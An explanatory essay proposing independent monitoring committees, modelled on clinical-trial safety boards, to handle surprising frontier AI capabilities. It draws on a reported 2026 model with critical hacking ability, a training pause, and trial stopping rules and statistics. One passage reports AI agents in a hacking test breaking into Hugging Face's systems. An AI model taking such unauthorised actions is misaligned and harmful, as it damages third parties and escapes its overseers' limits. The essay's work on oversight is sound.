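# Independent monitoring committees as a model for escalating AI capability surprises

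## What trial monitoring committees do, and the problem of unexpected AI capabilities

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models test them for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems. Sometimes the tests show that a model can do far more than the company forecast. The first people to see those results work for the company, which usually gains by carrying on. For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that August that the company could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests "over the past few days". Fortune (2026) reported that the company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity, in which customers use its models to prevent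 attacks, as a critical revenue stream. OpenAI therefore hoped to sell the same skill that made Astra dangerous. This does not show that OpenAI judged the results badly, and it did suspend some of the work, but the company itself decided how to respond.

Medicine faced a similar problem in the 1960s. The company or agency testing a drug may badly want it to succeed, as may the doctors running the trial, but somebody has to check whether patients are being harmed. Large trials usually give this job to a monitoring committee, an independent group that reviews results as they accumulate and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The most common names for it are probably "data monitoring committee" (DMC) and "data and safety monitoring board" (DSMB), according to *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (Ellenberg, Fleming and DeMets, 2002). An AI monitoring committee,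 which is still hypothetical, would receive evidence of unexpected capabilities in the same way and could pause work on a model.

### How a randomised trial works

The Coronary Drug Project, an American heart trial that began in the 1960s, was among the first trials to have such a committee. It compared five drug treatments with a placebo, an inert capsule, in men who had survived a heart attack. Its sponsor, the company or agency that starts a trial and is responsible for it, was the National Heart Institute, part of the US National Institutes of Health. Its investigators, the doctors and researchers who enrol and treat the patients, worked at 53 centres.

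NHLBI's *Coronary Drug Project (CDP)*, an archive record from the institute's successor, reports that of 8,341 men, roughly 1,100 went into each of the five treatment groups and 2,789 into the control group, which took the placebo. Assignment was random, so the groups differed at the start only by luck, and if many more men died in one of them, the drug was the likely reason. The trial was also double blind, meaning that neither the men nor their doctors knew what was in the capsules, which all looked the same. Blinding matters because a doctor who knows that a patient is on the new drug may watch him more closely or read an ambiguous symptom more hopefully.

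The main outcome was death from any cause within five years. CDEK, a database of drug research at Washington University in St. Louis, dates the first random assignment to March 1966 and the last to October 1969, so the last man to join would not complete his five years until October 1974. Three of the five treatments ended before then. High-dose oestrogen was stopped in 1970, after men taking it had more non-fatal complications than men on placebo. Dextrothyroxine, a thyroid compound, was stopped late in 1971 after an excess of deaths in that group. Low-dose oestrogen was stopped in 1973 because it showed no sign of saving lives. If the trial had continued every treatment to the planned end, some of the 1,110 men assigned to dextrothyroxine could have taken it for almost three more years.

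In the textbook chapter *Monitoring Committees*, DeMets, Furberg and Friedman call checking results early a moral obligation for everyone involved in a trial. This obligation conflicts with blinding, because investigators who see that one group is doing worse may stop enrolling patients or quietly take them off the study capsules, and then the trial can no longer answer its question. A sponsor who sees the same figures might be tempted to adjust the analysis. Someone other than the people running the trial therefore needs to check the results.

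### What the committee sees, and who decides

A monitoring committee needs specialists in the disease and one or two experts in trial design and statistics. Many committees also include an ethicist or a patient advocate. Before anyone sees results, the sponsor and the members agree on a charter, which sets the committee's membership, powers, access to data and procedures. In a long trial, the committee meets every six to twelve months, or when the trial reaches a set number of patients or of outcomes such as deaths. A planned look at the results before the trial ends is called an interim analysis.

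Investigators and the sponsor's representatives can attend the open part of each meeting to discuss enrolment, missing data and other practical matters. Then they leave, and a statistician shows the committee the unblinded data, which give the outcomes for each treatment group. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes in its draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), that often no other group has access to these data.

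If the committee finds no problems, it advises the sponsor to continue the trial. It may instead ask for a change, such as excluding a type of patient who seems to be coming to harm or adding a newly observed side effect to the consent form. It can also recommend dropping one treatment group or stopping the trial altogether. The grounds for stopping listed by DeMets and colleagues include harm, overwhelming benefit, too few patients or outcomes to answer the trial's question, and an answer from another study that makes the trial pointless or unethical.

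Repeated looks at the data create a statistical problem, because each one is another chance for a random fluctuation to look like a real effect. Committees therefore use stopping boundaries, which are levels of evidence fixed in advance at which they should consider stopping the trial, though reaching one does not oblige them to stop. According to DeMets and colleagues, deciding whether side effects are bad enough to end a trial is often more a medical and ethical decision than a statistical one, and a committee may require less certainty to stop for harm than for benefit.

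A monitoring committee can only recommend what a trial should do. Under the FDA draft, the sponsor decides and may reject the committee's advice. Individual trials can give the decision to someone else. In *Rationale and design of EXPLORE*, the published plan for a trial of reopening blocked heart arteries, the board may recommend stopping, but the trial's executive committee makes every final decision. Monitoring committees therefore have less formal power than the word "independent" might suggest.

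### Where the committees came from

The Coronary Drug Project had a Policy Board of outside scientists, but at first the investigators saw the outcome data as they came in. The National Heart Institute was unsure how best to organise such a large trial, and in 1967 it commissioned a report from a group under Bernard Greenberg. The Greenberg report recommended oversight by senior scientists who contributed no data to the study. It also stated that "a mechanism must be developed for early termination", and that the institute should never stop a study without advice from consultants.

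In April 1968 the Policy Board recommended that the investigators stop receiving outcome data and that a Safety Monitoring Committee review the data instead. This committee was hardly independent by later standards. Its first members were staff of the institute and of the trial's data centre, the chairman of the investigators' steering committee, the director of the centre that read the electrocardiograms, and one outside statistician. More outsiders joined later. The committee took safety concerns to the Policy Board, which advised the institute. DeMets and colleagues report that essentially every later cooperative trial funded by the institute had a separate committee to review outcomes. *Early methodological developments for clinical trials* describes how the report's call for periodic review also led to research into the mathematics of repeated looks at trial data.

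These first sponsors were public agencies with nothing to sell. According to the FDA, drug companies began using monitoring committees more widely in the 1990s, especially in trials for diseases that often kill or disable. By 2002 demand was so high that Ellenberg and colleagues thought it was increasingly difficult to find even a few members with previous committee experience for every committee. Drug-company trials are the closer parallel for AI because the companies that train frontier models, the most advanced of their time, also sell the models they test.

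### How a developer learns what its model can do

A company that trains frontier models, called a developer, corresponds to the sponsor of a trial. It makes a model in a training run, which can last for weeks or months, as software adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts text and other data well. A later stage is usually reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the software makes high-scoring behavior more likely. During the run, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Staff can test a checkpoint while the run continues, much as a committee can examine a trial at its midpoint.

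A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially anything dangerous. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed that researchers run such tests at regular intervals during training, and that developers delay or pause a run if the results are worrying enough. In one test from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company collected 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and measured how often Astra could turn them into working attacks. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which the test was not designed to measure.

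Developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they will respond to such results. These policies cover dangerous capabilities, the safeguards they require and who decides. They contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability named in advance that trigger added safeguards or a pause. Laws can set thresholds too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Like a stopping boundary, a capability threshold is written down before the results arrive, but it is much vaguer. OpenAI's definition does not specify how many systems count as "many", and it comes with no calculated rate of false alarms.

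Before a model is released, the developer's staff normally use it for programming and research. The danger can begin during this period or earlier. A model with strong hacking skills could do damage from inside the developer's network during training or testing, so OpenAI requires safeguards against unauthorised actions during internal development as well as after release.

An AI developer's engineers and evaluators work unblinded and see the scores first, while outsiders depend heavily on what the developer passes on. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had told the US government about Astra's delay voluntarily. An AI monitoring committee would therefore start from a weaker position than a trial committee, which often holds figures that the sponsor has never seen.

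### Surprises, incidents and expected crossings

A capability surprise is evidence that a model can do markedly more than its developer had forecast. Without a written forecast, staff can always say afterwards that they half expected the result. Shevlane and colleagues observed that developers often fail to foresee new capabilities, and wanted them to test earlier and experimental models and try to predict the results of the next run before starting it. OpenAI announced "significant advancements" with Astra but gave no earlier forecast to compare them with, so an outsider cannot tell how large the surprise was, or whether it was one. It still looks like a surprise from outside, because the results came within days and some of the company's internal work then lacked the security that such a model needed.

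A surprise need not involve any harm, but people easily confuse it with an incident, an event in which an AI system does harm or comes close to it. OpenAI had an incident that same summer. During a hacking test, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats the break-in and the Astra results as separate developments. After an incident, the main questions are what happened and which safeguard failed, and the model may have done only what its makers knew it could do. Public records can blur the distinction. OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026) is a partly machine-written entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, but it records a test result.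 An event can be both a surprise and an incident when a model causes damage in a way that nobody thought it could.

Developers also cross thresholds when they expect to. In June 2025, OpenAI saw that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology and set out the extra safeguards, testing and outside expertise it would use. In such cases, a reviewer mainly needs to check that the developer has carried out its plan. Developers can't prepare in this way for a surprise. A surprising capability can also fall below every threshold, or be of a kind that no threshold covers, and a committee that acted only on thresholds would miss it.

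### What a pause can cover

A pause is a temporary stop, and the word means little until one knows what has stopped. OpenAI's measures in the summer of 2026 show how finely a developer can divide the work. It can pause:

- training already under way, as when OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks;
- a run that has not started (OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold after those two weeks were over);
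- testing, since an evaluation that gives a model tools or a route to the internet can itself do damage;
- internal use, either all of it or only the activities that lack adequate security;
- release, to everyone or, as with Astra's most advanced hacking skills, to all but a small group of testers.

An AI company can stop testing a model, using it internally or releasing it without stopping the other two. For example, a company that delays a release can go on using the model internally for months. Halting tests makes it harder to decide when it is safe to resume, because tests supply much of the evidence for that decision. Clinical trials can also be stopped in part. The Coronary Drug Project ended three treatments and continued the rest.

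Several kinds of evidence can help assess whether an outside committee could handle such decisions. The written rules for trial committees define their powers and access to data, and statistical theory explains how to set a stopping point before the results come in. Case histories of trials can show how a warning is passed on or lost, but only surveys of many committees can show how often that happens. For AI, measurement studies test whether anyone can forecast or detect a jump in capability. Company policies and laws determine who must be told about it and who can order a pause, and the events of 2026 are early evidence of what developers do in practice.

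## The written rules: conflicts of interest, confidentiality and the route of a recommendation

US regulations require a sponsor to set up a monitoring committee only when a trial enrols emergency patients without their consent, such as people whose hearts have just stopped. An institutional review board (IRB), the ethics board that approves and oversees research on people at a hospital or university, can allow such a trial under certain conditions, one of which is an independent monitoring committee. In all other trials, the FDA leaves the choice to the sponsor.

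Nearly everything else is advice. In *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), the FDA says it uses "should" for recommendations, which are not binding unless the text cites a law or regulation. The agency recommends a committee for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or major illness, but not for most other studies, because committees take resources and complicate a trial. The draft guidance of February 2024 would replace this document, but in July 2026 the FDA still listed the draft as neither final nor in effect, so the 2006 text remains official.

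European regulators use their own guidance and an international standard from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators agree on common rules for drug research. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) is the current edition of the ICH's main text on running trials, and most of it took effect in the European Union in July 2025. Under this guideline a sponsor "may consider" a committee, which is weaker than the FDA draft's strong recommendation to have one when patients risk death or serious illness. An older ICH text, E9, covers the statistics of interim analyses.

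The European Medicines Agency gives more detailed European advice in its *Guideline on Data Monitoring Committees* (2005) and a supplement, *Questions and answers on Data Monitoring Committees issues* (2020). Teerenstra (2025), a statistician who helped write the supplement, reported that regulators were planning to revise the guideline.

Advice can still become compulsory for a particular trial, because public funders such as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) require committees in some of the trials they pay for. According to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*, the NIH proposed in November 2026 to extend its monitoring policy to all the clinical research it supports, almost two-thirds of which is not trials. Each study would need an approved monitoring plan, matched to its risks, before any work with participants began.

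Ethics boards can also press for a committee. The FDA draft advises them to ask whether a dangerous trial has one. The law firm King & Spalding wrote in *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024) that this might make boards more likely to reject a trial without one.

These documents set out how committees are meant to behave. They are good evidence of what regulators think can go wrong, but they can't show whether sponsors and members follow the advice.

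### Choosing members and screening them for conflicts

The sponsor, or the steering committee that helps to run the trial, appoints the monitoring committee's members. The sponsor usually also defines the monitoring committee's task and pays its members. The FDA acknowledged in 2006 that monitoring committees are therefore "rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor", and described independence as a matter of degree. The agency's conflict-of-interest rules are meant to remove the other ties.

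Committee members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor apart from their fee. The FDA draft extends this to the sponsor's direct competitors. Members should also have no other role in the trial, so its investigators should not serve. Friendships and working relationships with the sponsor's staff can also disqualify a member if they seem likely to affect the member's judgment.

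Besides financial conflicts, someone known for strong views on the treatment may have what the FDA calls an intellectual conflict. In 2006 the agency thought such people might not be the best choice, and in the draft it considers them usually inappropriate. Candidates should also disclose whether they sit on committees for related or competing products.

Conflict-of-interest rules shrink an already small pool of qualified committee members. The people who know most about a disease have often worked with the companies that make drugs for it, and the FDA concedes that a rigid definition of independence could exclude them. Hayes (2024) reports in *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees* that PhRMA, the US drug industry's trade association, asked for more flexibility for this reason. Samsung Bioepis, a South Korean drug maker, made a similar request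 for rare diseases and argued that disclosing a past connection can matter as much as the connection itself. Companies would benefit from looser rules, but Ellenberg and colleagues were already worried about the shortage of qualified members in 2002. An AI monitoring committee might find it even harder to recruit members, since many of the people who can judge a frontier model work for a developer.

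The draft also omits the FDA's 2006 suggestion that a committee might benefit from a member who has the disease, or a close relative of someone who does, provided that this person was not taking part in the trial. Hayes reported that the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation asked the agency to put patient representation back.

### What goes into the charter

Either the sponsor or the committee can write the charter, as long as the other agrees. Ideally, it takes effect before the first patient enrols. If people who had seen the results could rewrite the procedures, nobody could rule out that they had done so to get the answer they wanted.

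Under the FDA draft, a charter should cover at least:

- the criteria for choosing members, the checks for conflicts, and the procedure for removing a member or disbanding the committee, including an explanation to the FDA;
- the meeting schedule, the quorum, the conditions for calling an extra meeting, and who may attend each part;
- the planned interim analyses and any side effects that need special attention;
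- who prepares the unblinded reports, where they keep them, and who else may read them.

The clause on disbanding is important because a sponsor that could quietly dismiss its committee would have little need to overrule it.

A charter also limits the committee. Members who have seen unblinded results may recommend changes that protect patients, but they should not redesign the trial, because they could, for example, choose a new main outcome already knowing which one made the drug look good. The charter should also include the plan for stopping early. The committee and the sponsor agree on that plan and the format of the reports at a first meeting, ideally before the trial begins. British researchers have published a model charter that sponsors can adapt.

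### Who sees the results

The person who turns the trial's records into a report comparing the groups learns the results before the committee does. The FDA prefers this person to be an independent statistician from outside the sponsor who takes no part in managing the trial. This statistician presents the figures but is not a member of the committee, which has its own voting statistician.

The FDA explained the reason in 2006. If the trial's managers are discussing whether to change the main outcome and their statistician has seen the interim results, those results will influence any opinion the statistician gives. Even a statistician who says nothing may reveal the answer through a facial expression. Still, many trials had used one statistician for both jobs, and the agency thought this had mostly worked well. An outside statistician may know less about the trial and still faces some of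 the pressure, because the sponsor pays them too.

Reports often call the groups A and B in case a copy reaches the wrong person, and members receive the key separately. The FDA thinks members should have the key, although some people have argued against this. Its reason is that the same difference in deaths can lead to opposite decisions, depending on which group has more. Extra deaths among patients on the new drug might justify stopping the trial, while an equal excess in the control group might not be strong enough evidence that the drug works to justify stopping. The agency treats figures labelled A and B as unblinded for everyone outside the committee and its statisticians.

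The European Medicines Agency's edition of the ICH guideline adds that a sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data in the systems that collect them, because it could then alter the data without leaving a trace. An AI developer normally has that kind of control over its own test results.

In the open part of a meeting, the sponsor can tell the committee about outside news, such as the results of a similar trial. FDA staff may also attend this part. Members see the unblinded results in the closed part. If a sponsor insists on sending someone to it, the FDA recommends that members be able to hold a further "executive" session alone. The minutes are also divided into open and closed parts. Members generally keep the closed part to themselves until the trial ends, after which the FDA may ask for it. The sponsor gets a short written report, which may be a single sentence advising that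 the trial continue.

The FDA's draft has caused some confusion about whether the closed report should cover benefits as well as harms. King & Spalding saw the draft's emphasis on covering both as a major shift from 2006, because the agency now thinks that a committee can't judge a drug's risks without knowing how well it works. But another passage advises that a group reviewing unblinded side effects, which could be a monitoring committee, should not see data on effectiveness. Hayes reported that AdvaMed, a trade association for medical device makers, objected that the FDA had given no reason for this, and that the drug company Regeneron asked for clearer wording. Both comments are fair, because the agency probably meant a separate safety team that only decides which side effects to report, but didn't say so.

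### Following one recommendation

In 2006 the FDA used the example of a trial of a new diabetes drug. Diabetes raises the risk of a heart attack, so when one patient on the drug has a heart attack, neither the investigator nor the sponsor can tell whether the drug caused it. The committee can compare the groups. At its third meeting, for example, the statistician might report 31 heart attacks among patients on the drug and 14 in an equally large control group.

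In closed session, the members ask whether the two groups were alike at the start and whether all the centres have sent in their latest records. They look at how well the drug is treating the diabetes, and they may ask for further analyses. They also have to allow for chance, because anyone who compares dozens of side effects will find some that are more common in one group. Still, they usually need less proof of harm than of benefit.

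The committee recommends that the sponsor stop enrolling patients until the next set of results is in.

The chair sends the recommendation to the sponsor in writing, then discusses it with them so that they can ask questions. The FDA advises committees to include only the data that the sponsor needs to make a reasonable decision. The chair might therefore describe the excess of heart attacks without revealing how well the drug controls blood sugar.

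The sponsor now has to decide what to do about enrolment and work out whom to tell. US regulations require it to investigate such a recommendation as a possible reportable event. If it concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the excess, it must send the finding and the supporting evidence to the FDA and inform every investigator. The investigators are generally responsible for telling their ethics boards. A trial may have dozens of these boards, each covering its own hospital. They normally see only blinded data, so they depend on the sponsor and investigators to learn of the problem.

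Other events bring other duties, and not all of them are legally binding:

| Event | Whom the sponsor tells | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The committee makes a safety recommendation about less serious effects, such as a lower dose | FDA | FDA advice |
| The sponsor ends a trial over safety | FDA, promptly | US regulations |
| The sponsor suspends or ends a trial for any reason | Investigators, regulators and ethics boards, with the reasons | ICH guideline |
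| The sponsor wants to change the trial's plan | Ethics boards and, where the rules require it, the FDA, before the change unless patients are in immediate danger | US regulations |

The duty to report a suspected side effect has a weak point because it depends on the sponsor's own conclusion. If the sponsor decided that the 31 heart attacks were due to chance, that rule would not require a report, although the FDA recommends that sponsors pass on every safety recommendation.

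In the draft, the FDA also says that a committee may need stronger evidence to recommend ending a trial than a sponsor needs to report a possible risk. A rule for AI could make the same distinction by requiring developers to tell a regulator about a worrying test result even if the evidence is not yet strong enough to justify a pause.

### Why the sponsor learns so little and still decides

The rule about minimum data exists because the trial may continue. Many trials last for years, and in that time rivals publish results, regulators approve new drugs and doctors adopt better tests, so a sponsor may want to change its trial. The FDA warned in 2006 that if the sponsor has seen the interim results, nobody can measure or correct for their influence on the change. Not seeing the results can also protect a company from trouble under securities law, because it then holds no secret figures that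 might move its share price. FDA staff usually stay blinded too, so that interim results don't influence their view of proposed changes.

Companies often want an early look at a trial's results, for instance to decide whether to build a factory. The FDA discourages this, but suggests that a company with a compelling need send the committee written questions, preferably ones with a yes or no answer. Only employees who need the answers should see them, and those employees should then stay out of running the trial.

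As a result, the sponsor decides knowing much less than the committee does. This probably gives the committee's advice more weight than its formal status suggests, because a sponsor that wants to disagree has few figures to support its case. An AI developer, by contrast, could dispute a committee's reading of the figures in detail.

The sponsor has the final say because it is answerable for the trial. Mezher (2020), in *EMA offers new Q&A on data monitoring committees*, quotes the European Medicines Agency's reasoning that "ultimate responsibility" rests with the sponsor, which must therefore reach its own conclusion. Similarly, under the ICH guideline, a sponsor can hand over tasks to contractors but remains responsible for the safety of participants.

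The FDA wrote in 2006 that it would hardly ever tell a sponsor what to decide. But it does want to talk to sponsors that are thinking of stopping a trial early because a drug works. A shortened trial may leave too little evidence about safety or how long the benefit lasts.

A European sponsor that rejects its committee's advice should justify and document the decision, as Mezher reported. If the advice was to stop the trial, the EMA also recommends, but does not require, that the sponsor notify the ethics committee and regulators, according to CenterWatch's *EMA Publishes Nine Q&As Discussing New DMC Guidelines* (2020).

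Neither of the FDA's texts contains a comparable procedure for disagreements. In its 2006 guidance, the FDA does point out that an ethics board may act on information from any appropriate source, including a committee's recommendation to the sponsor. A board can suspend its approval of the trial at the hospital it oversees. A sponsor that overrules its monitoring committee can therefore still lose some trial sites, provided that someone tells the boards what the committee recommended.

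### Short trials and early trials

A six-week trial can end before a committee that meets every six months has reviewed any of its data. If such a trial is risky, the FDA's draft guidance recommends planning pauses into it. In a dose-escalation study, for example, a small group of patients takes a low dose and the next group takes a higher one, so the committee can review the first group's results before each increase. The FDA's 2006 guidance describes the same method for trials that enrol patients in batches. The draft also allows one or more independent monitors to do the job without a full committee, which is quicker.

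The scheduled pause is probably the rule that best fits AI training, which may be over in weeks. Because the pause is planned from the start, nobody has to prove that something is wrong before the work stops.

Early drug trials are closer to AI development in another respect. They often have no control group, and the investigators and the sponsor know the results as they arrive. The FDA thinks most of these trials do not need an independent committee. It makes an exception for trials with unusually high risks, such as those testing a very new kind of treatment. It also suggests that sponsors consider a committee when the investigator is also the product's manufacturer and may have strong financial or intellectual reasons to carry on. There is little confidentiality to protect in these trials, but a committee can offer an independent opinion on whether the knowledge to be gained is worth the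 danger.

Hayes reported that PhRMA complained that the 2024 draft neglects early trials. The association argued that a sponsor's team needs access to the data throughout these exploratory studies, so an independent statistician may be unnecessary. This argument seems reasonable on confidentiality, but it does not address the FDA's other concern, that a manufacturer would be judging its own product.

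### Sharing results between trials

A company may test one drug in several trials at once, each with its own committee. A rare side effect might then turn up twice in one trial and three times in another without alarming either committee. In 2006 the FDA accepted that two committees could compare confidential results, but only in rare cases where they were considering an early stop and the evidence was ambiguous, for example because the side effect seemed biologically implausible. The agency was cautious because trials that share interim results no longer count as fully independent evidence.

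The FDA is more welcoming in the draft, which suggests that "program-wide" committees could help when an unexpected safety problem arises in one of several closely related trials, and that changes made to protect patients in one trial should be matched in the others. If the trials have committees with different members, the committees' charters should explain how they will share information. The FDA also notes that some sponsors now use a single committee for a drug's whole development programme, which largely avoids the problem of sharing information between committees.

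The FDA sometimes knows more than any committee, because it reviews applications and safety reports from many trials. When it has important safety information about the drug in a trial, or about a related product from the same sponsor, it can ask the sponsor to confirm that the trial's committee has taken it into account. It can also ask to meet the committee, but the sponsor makes the arrangements. Under the 2006 guidance, committees that want to share results with each other would typically each need their sponsor's express consent.

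## Statistical theory: how stopping boundaries are fixed in advance

Testing a trial's results repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm, and statisticians can calculate by how much. They commonly accept a 5% chance that a drug that does nothing will appear to have an effect, but that 5% applies to a single test. If a monitoring committee tests five times at equal intervals, each time at that 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

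In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published calculations of how repeated looks at accumulating data raise the chance of a false alarm. If each look uses a 5% significance threshold, the chance is 8% for two looks, 19% for ten and 25% for twenty, according to SISCER's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), lecture notes from a summer school in statistics at the University of Washington. Five separate tests would have a 23% chance, which is higher than for five looks by a committee, because each look includes all the earlier data. With unlimited looks, a false alarm is certain.

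A committee that checks trial data repeatedly can limit the overall false-positive rate by demanding stronger evidence at each look. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts how McPherson showed that a committee with ten looks could keep this rate at 5% by testing at the 1.07% level each time. He also wanted the trial's plan to specify the number and timing of the looks. Later statisticians asked whether the evidence should be equally strong at every stage.

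### Three boundaries for one trial

A hypothetical trial assigns 1,000 patients to a drug and 1,000 to a placebo. The committee counts deaths each time another 200 patients in each group have finished, so its fifth look is the final analysis. At each look, it calculates a z-score by dividing the difference in deaths by its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to luck alone. If the drug does nothing, a single test has a 5% chance of giving a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction.

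The table gives invented results for this trial, with the z-score that each of three well-known rules would require.

| Look | Deaths on placebo | Deaths on drug | z-score | Haybittle-Peto | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 34 | 1.02 | 3.00 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 88 | 60 | 2.55 | 3.00 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 129 | 96 | 2.44 | 3.00 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 172 | 135 | 2.35 | 3.00 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
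| 5 | 213 | 173 | 2.27 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

A committee that made no correction would declare success at the second look, because 2.55 is well above 1.96.

The Haybittle-Peto rule, which dates from 1971, requires a z-score of 3 at every interim look and the ordinary 1.96 at the end. A z-score beyond 3 is so rare by chance (0.27% per look) that four early looks add at most about one percentage point to the 5% error rate. A later version removes that excess by using 3.09 for the interim looks and, in a five-look trial, about 2.03 for the last. The rule is simple, works whenever the committee meets, and makes success at the end only slightly harder, but it rarely stops a trial early.

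It can also produce an odd result, which SISCER calls a reversal of fortune. In the invented trial, a z-score of 2.35 is not enough at the fourth look, yet the trial succeeds at the fifth look with slightly weaker evidence, a z-score of 2.27.

Pocock's rule of 1977 uses the same threshold at every look. That threshold depends on how the z-scores are correlated. If the drug does nothing, each z-score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between two looks is the square root of the ratio of their sample sizes. That is 0.71 for the first two looks and 0.89 for the last two. A computer can use these correlations to calculate the chance that at least one of the five z-scores passes a given threshold. The statistician raises the threshold until that chance falls to 5%, at about 2.41.

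Under Pocock's rule, the invented trial would stop at the second look, and 1,200 patients would never have to enrol. The drawback is that the final look requires about 43 fewer deaths in the drug group, compared with about 35 in a trial with no interim looks. A trial that reached the final look with 40 fewer deaths would therefore fail under Pocock's rule. SISCER notes that Pocock himself recommends against the procedure.

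O'Brien and Fleming's boundary of 1979 starts very high and falls with each look. For five looks, the threshold at look number i is 4.56 divided by the square root of i, and statisticians find the 4.56 in the same way as Pocock's 2.41. Because of the square root, the difference in deaths needed to stop the trial is about the same at every look. In the invented trial, the drug group needs about 36 fewer deaths than the placebo group. The difference is 33 at the third look and 37 at the fourth, so the trial stops at the fourth. Under this rule, a trial that falls short at one look can succeed later only if the difference in deaths has grown.

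An O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary requires few extra patients. In a SISCER example with four looks, a trial that would need 165 patients per group without monitoring needs 168 with this boundary and 195 with a Pocock-type boundary. However, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary hardly ever lets the committee stop for benefit near the start. That may be wise, since staff are still learning the procedures then and the figures are unstable. At the second look of the invented trial, 22% of placebo patients and 15% of drug patients have died, a gap of seven percentage points. By the end the gap is four points, which illustrates how trials that stop early tend to overestimate a treatment's effect.

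### Spending the error rate over time

Pocock's rule and the O'Brien-Fleming rule both assume a set number of equally spaced looks. Committees can't always keep to that schedule, because patients may enrol slowly or a worrying report may make an extra meeting necessary. In 1983 Lan and DeMets proposed that the trial's plan instead specify how much of the permitted error rate, which statisticians call alpha, the committee may have used by each stage. The statistician then calculates the threshold for each look when it takes place.

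Their most popular spending function resembles the O'Brien-Fleming boundary. For a budget of 2.5% in the direction of benefit, which is half of the usual 5%, the amount spent is

A(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.241 / √t)]

Here t is the share of the planned data collected so far. In a trial that measures time until death, t is the share of expected deaths that have occurred, not the share of patients. Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x.

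Halfway through the trial, t is 0.5 and 2.241/√0.5 is 3.17. Since Φ(3.17) is 0.99924, the function has spent 2 × 0.00076, or about 0.0015, which is 6% of the budget. The version that resembles Pocock's rule, A(t) = 0.025 × ln(1 + 1.718t), has spent 0.0155 by the same point, or 62%.

SISCER works through an example of a trial that expects 200 deaths and uses the O'Brien-Fleming type of function. No one has to choose in advance the number of deaths after which the committee will meet. If it first meets after 58 deaths, t is 0.29 and the threshold is 4.00. If it meets again after 110 deaths, the threshold is 2.81, and at the end it is 1.97.

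The guarantee holds only if the timing of the looks doesn't depend on the results. A committee that sees a promising trend and calls an extra meeting to catch it at its peak has a higher chance of a false alarm than the plan allows.

### Stopping for futility

A committee can also recommend ending a trial that has little chance of success, which spares patients a useless treatment and frees money for better ones. It often relies on conditional power, the probability that the final result will be statistically significant given the data so far. SISCER derives the formula in a lecture on futility:

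CP = Φ[(z√t + θ(1 − t) − c) / √(1 − t)]

In this formula, z is the current z-score, t is the share of the data collected, and c is the threshold at the end. θ is the average final z-score the trial would produce under an assumed drug effect.

Suppose the invented trial had gone badly, with 113 deaths in each group at the third look. Then z is 0 and t is 0.6. The final O'Brien-Fleming threshold is 2.04. Suppose also that the designers had planned for a θ of 3.3, which gives a trial about a 90% chance of success at the outset. Conditional power is Φ[(0 + 3.3 × 0.4 − 2.04) / √0.4] = Φ(−1.14), or about 13%. If the drug now performed as the designers had hoped, it would prevent about 23 deaths among the remaining patients, but success would require preventing 36. If the drug has no effect, θ is 0 and the chance of success is less than one in a thousand.

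Committees commonly consider stopping a trial when its conditional power, the probability of a significant final result given the data so far, falls below 10 to 20%. This calculation usually assumes that the drug's true effect is as large as the trial's designers originally hoped. That assumption is optimistic for a drug that has shown no benefit so far, so a low figure is fairly convincing evidence that the trial is unlikely to succeed. Very early in a trial, the figure is almost never low because most of the data are still to come.

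A trial of low-dose methotrexate for preventing heart attacks and strokes had a futility rule from the start, with interim analyses planned at 50% and 75% of the expected events, and its committee recommended ending it in 2018. TRACK, a trial of a blood thinner in advanced kidney disease, had no such rule, but its committee still initiated a stop based on conditional power (Berry, 2026, *A Statistician Reads JAMA*).

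Futility is a poor reason to stop some trials. The Testosterone Trials tested a product that many older men were already using, and the investigators deliberately had no plan to stop for futility. A trial that ended early with an unclear result would have been less likely to persuade doctors or patients, and researchers also needed the safety data.

### Why harm needs less proof

Sponsors and committees often allow a higher error rate for harm than for benefit, for two reasons. A false finding of harm may deprive patients of a drug that would have helped, which is a serious loss, but it doesn't expose anyone to further danger, whereas a false finding of benefit can put a useless drug into general use. Participants are also taking a risk for the sake of others, and few would agree to continue until the evidence that a drug was killing them was as strong as the evidence needed to sell it. If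 the invented trial allowed a 5% error rate for harm instead of 2.5%, about 31 extra deaths on the drug would cross an O'Brien-Fleming boundary, compared with 36 fewer deaths for benefit.

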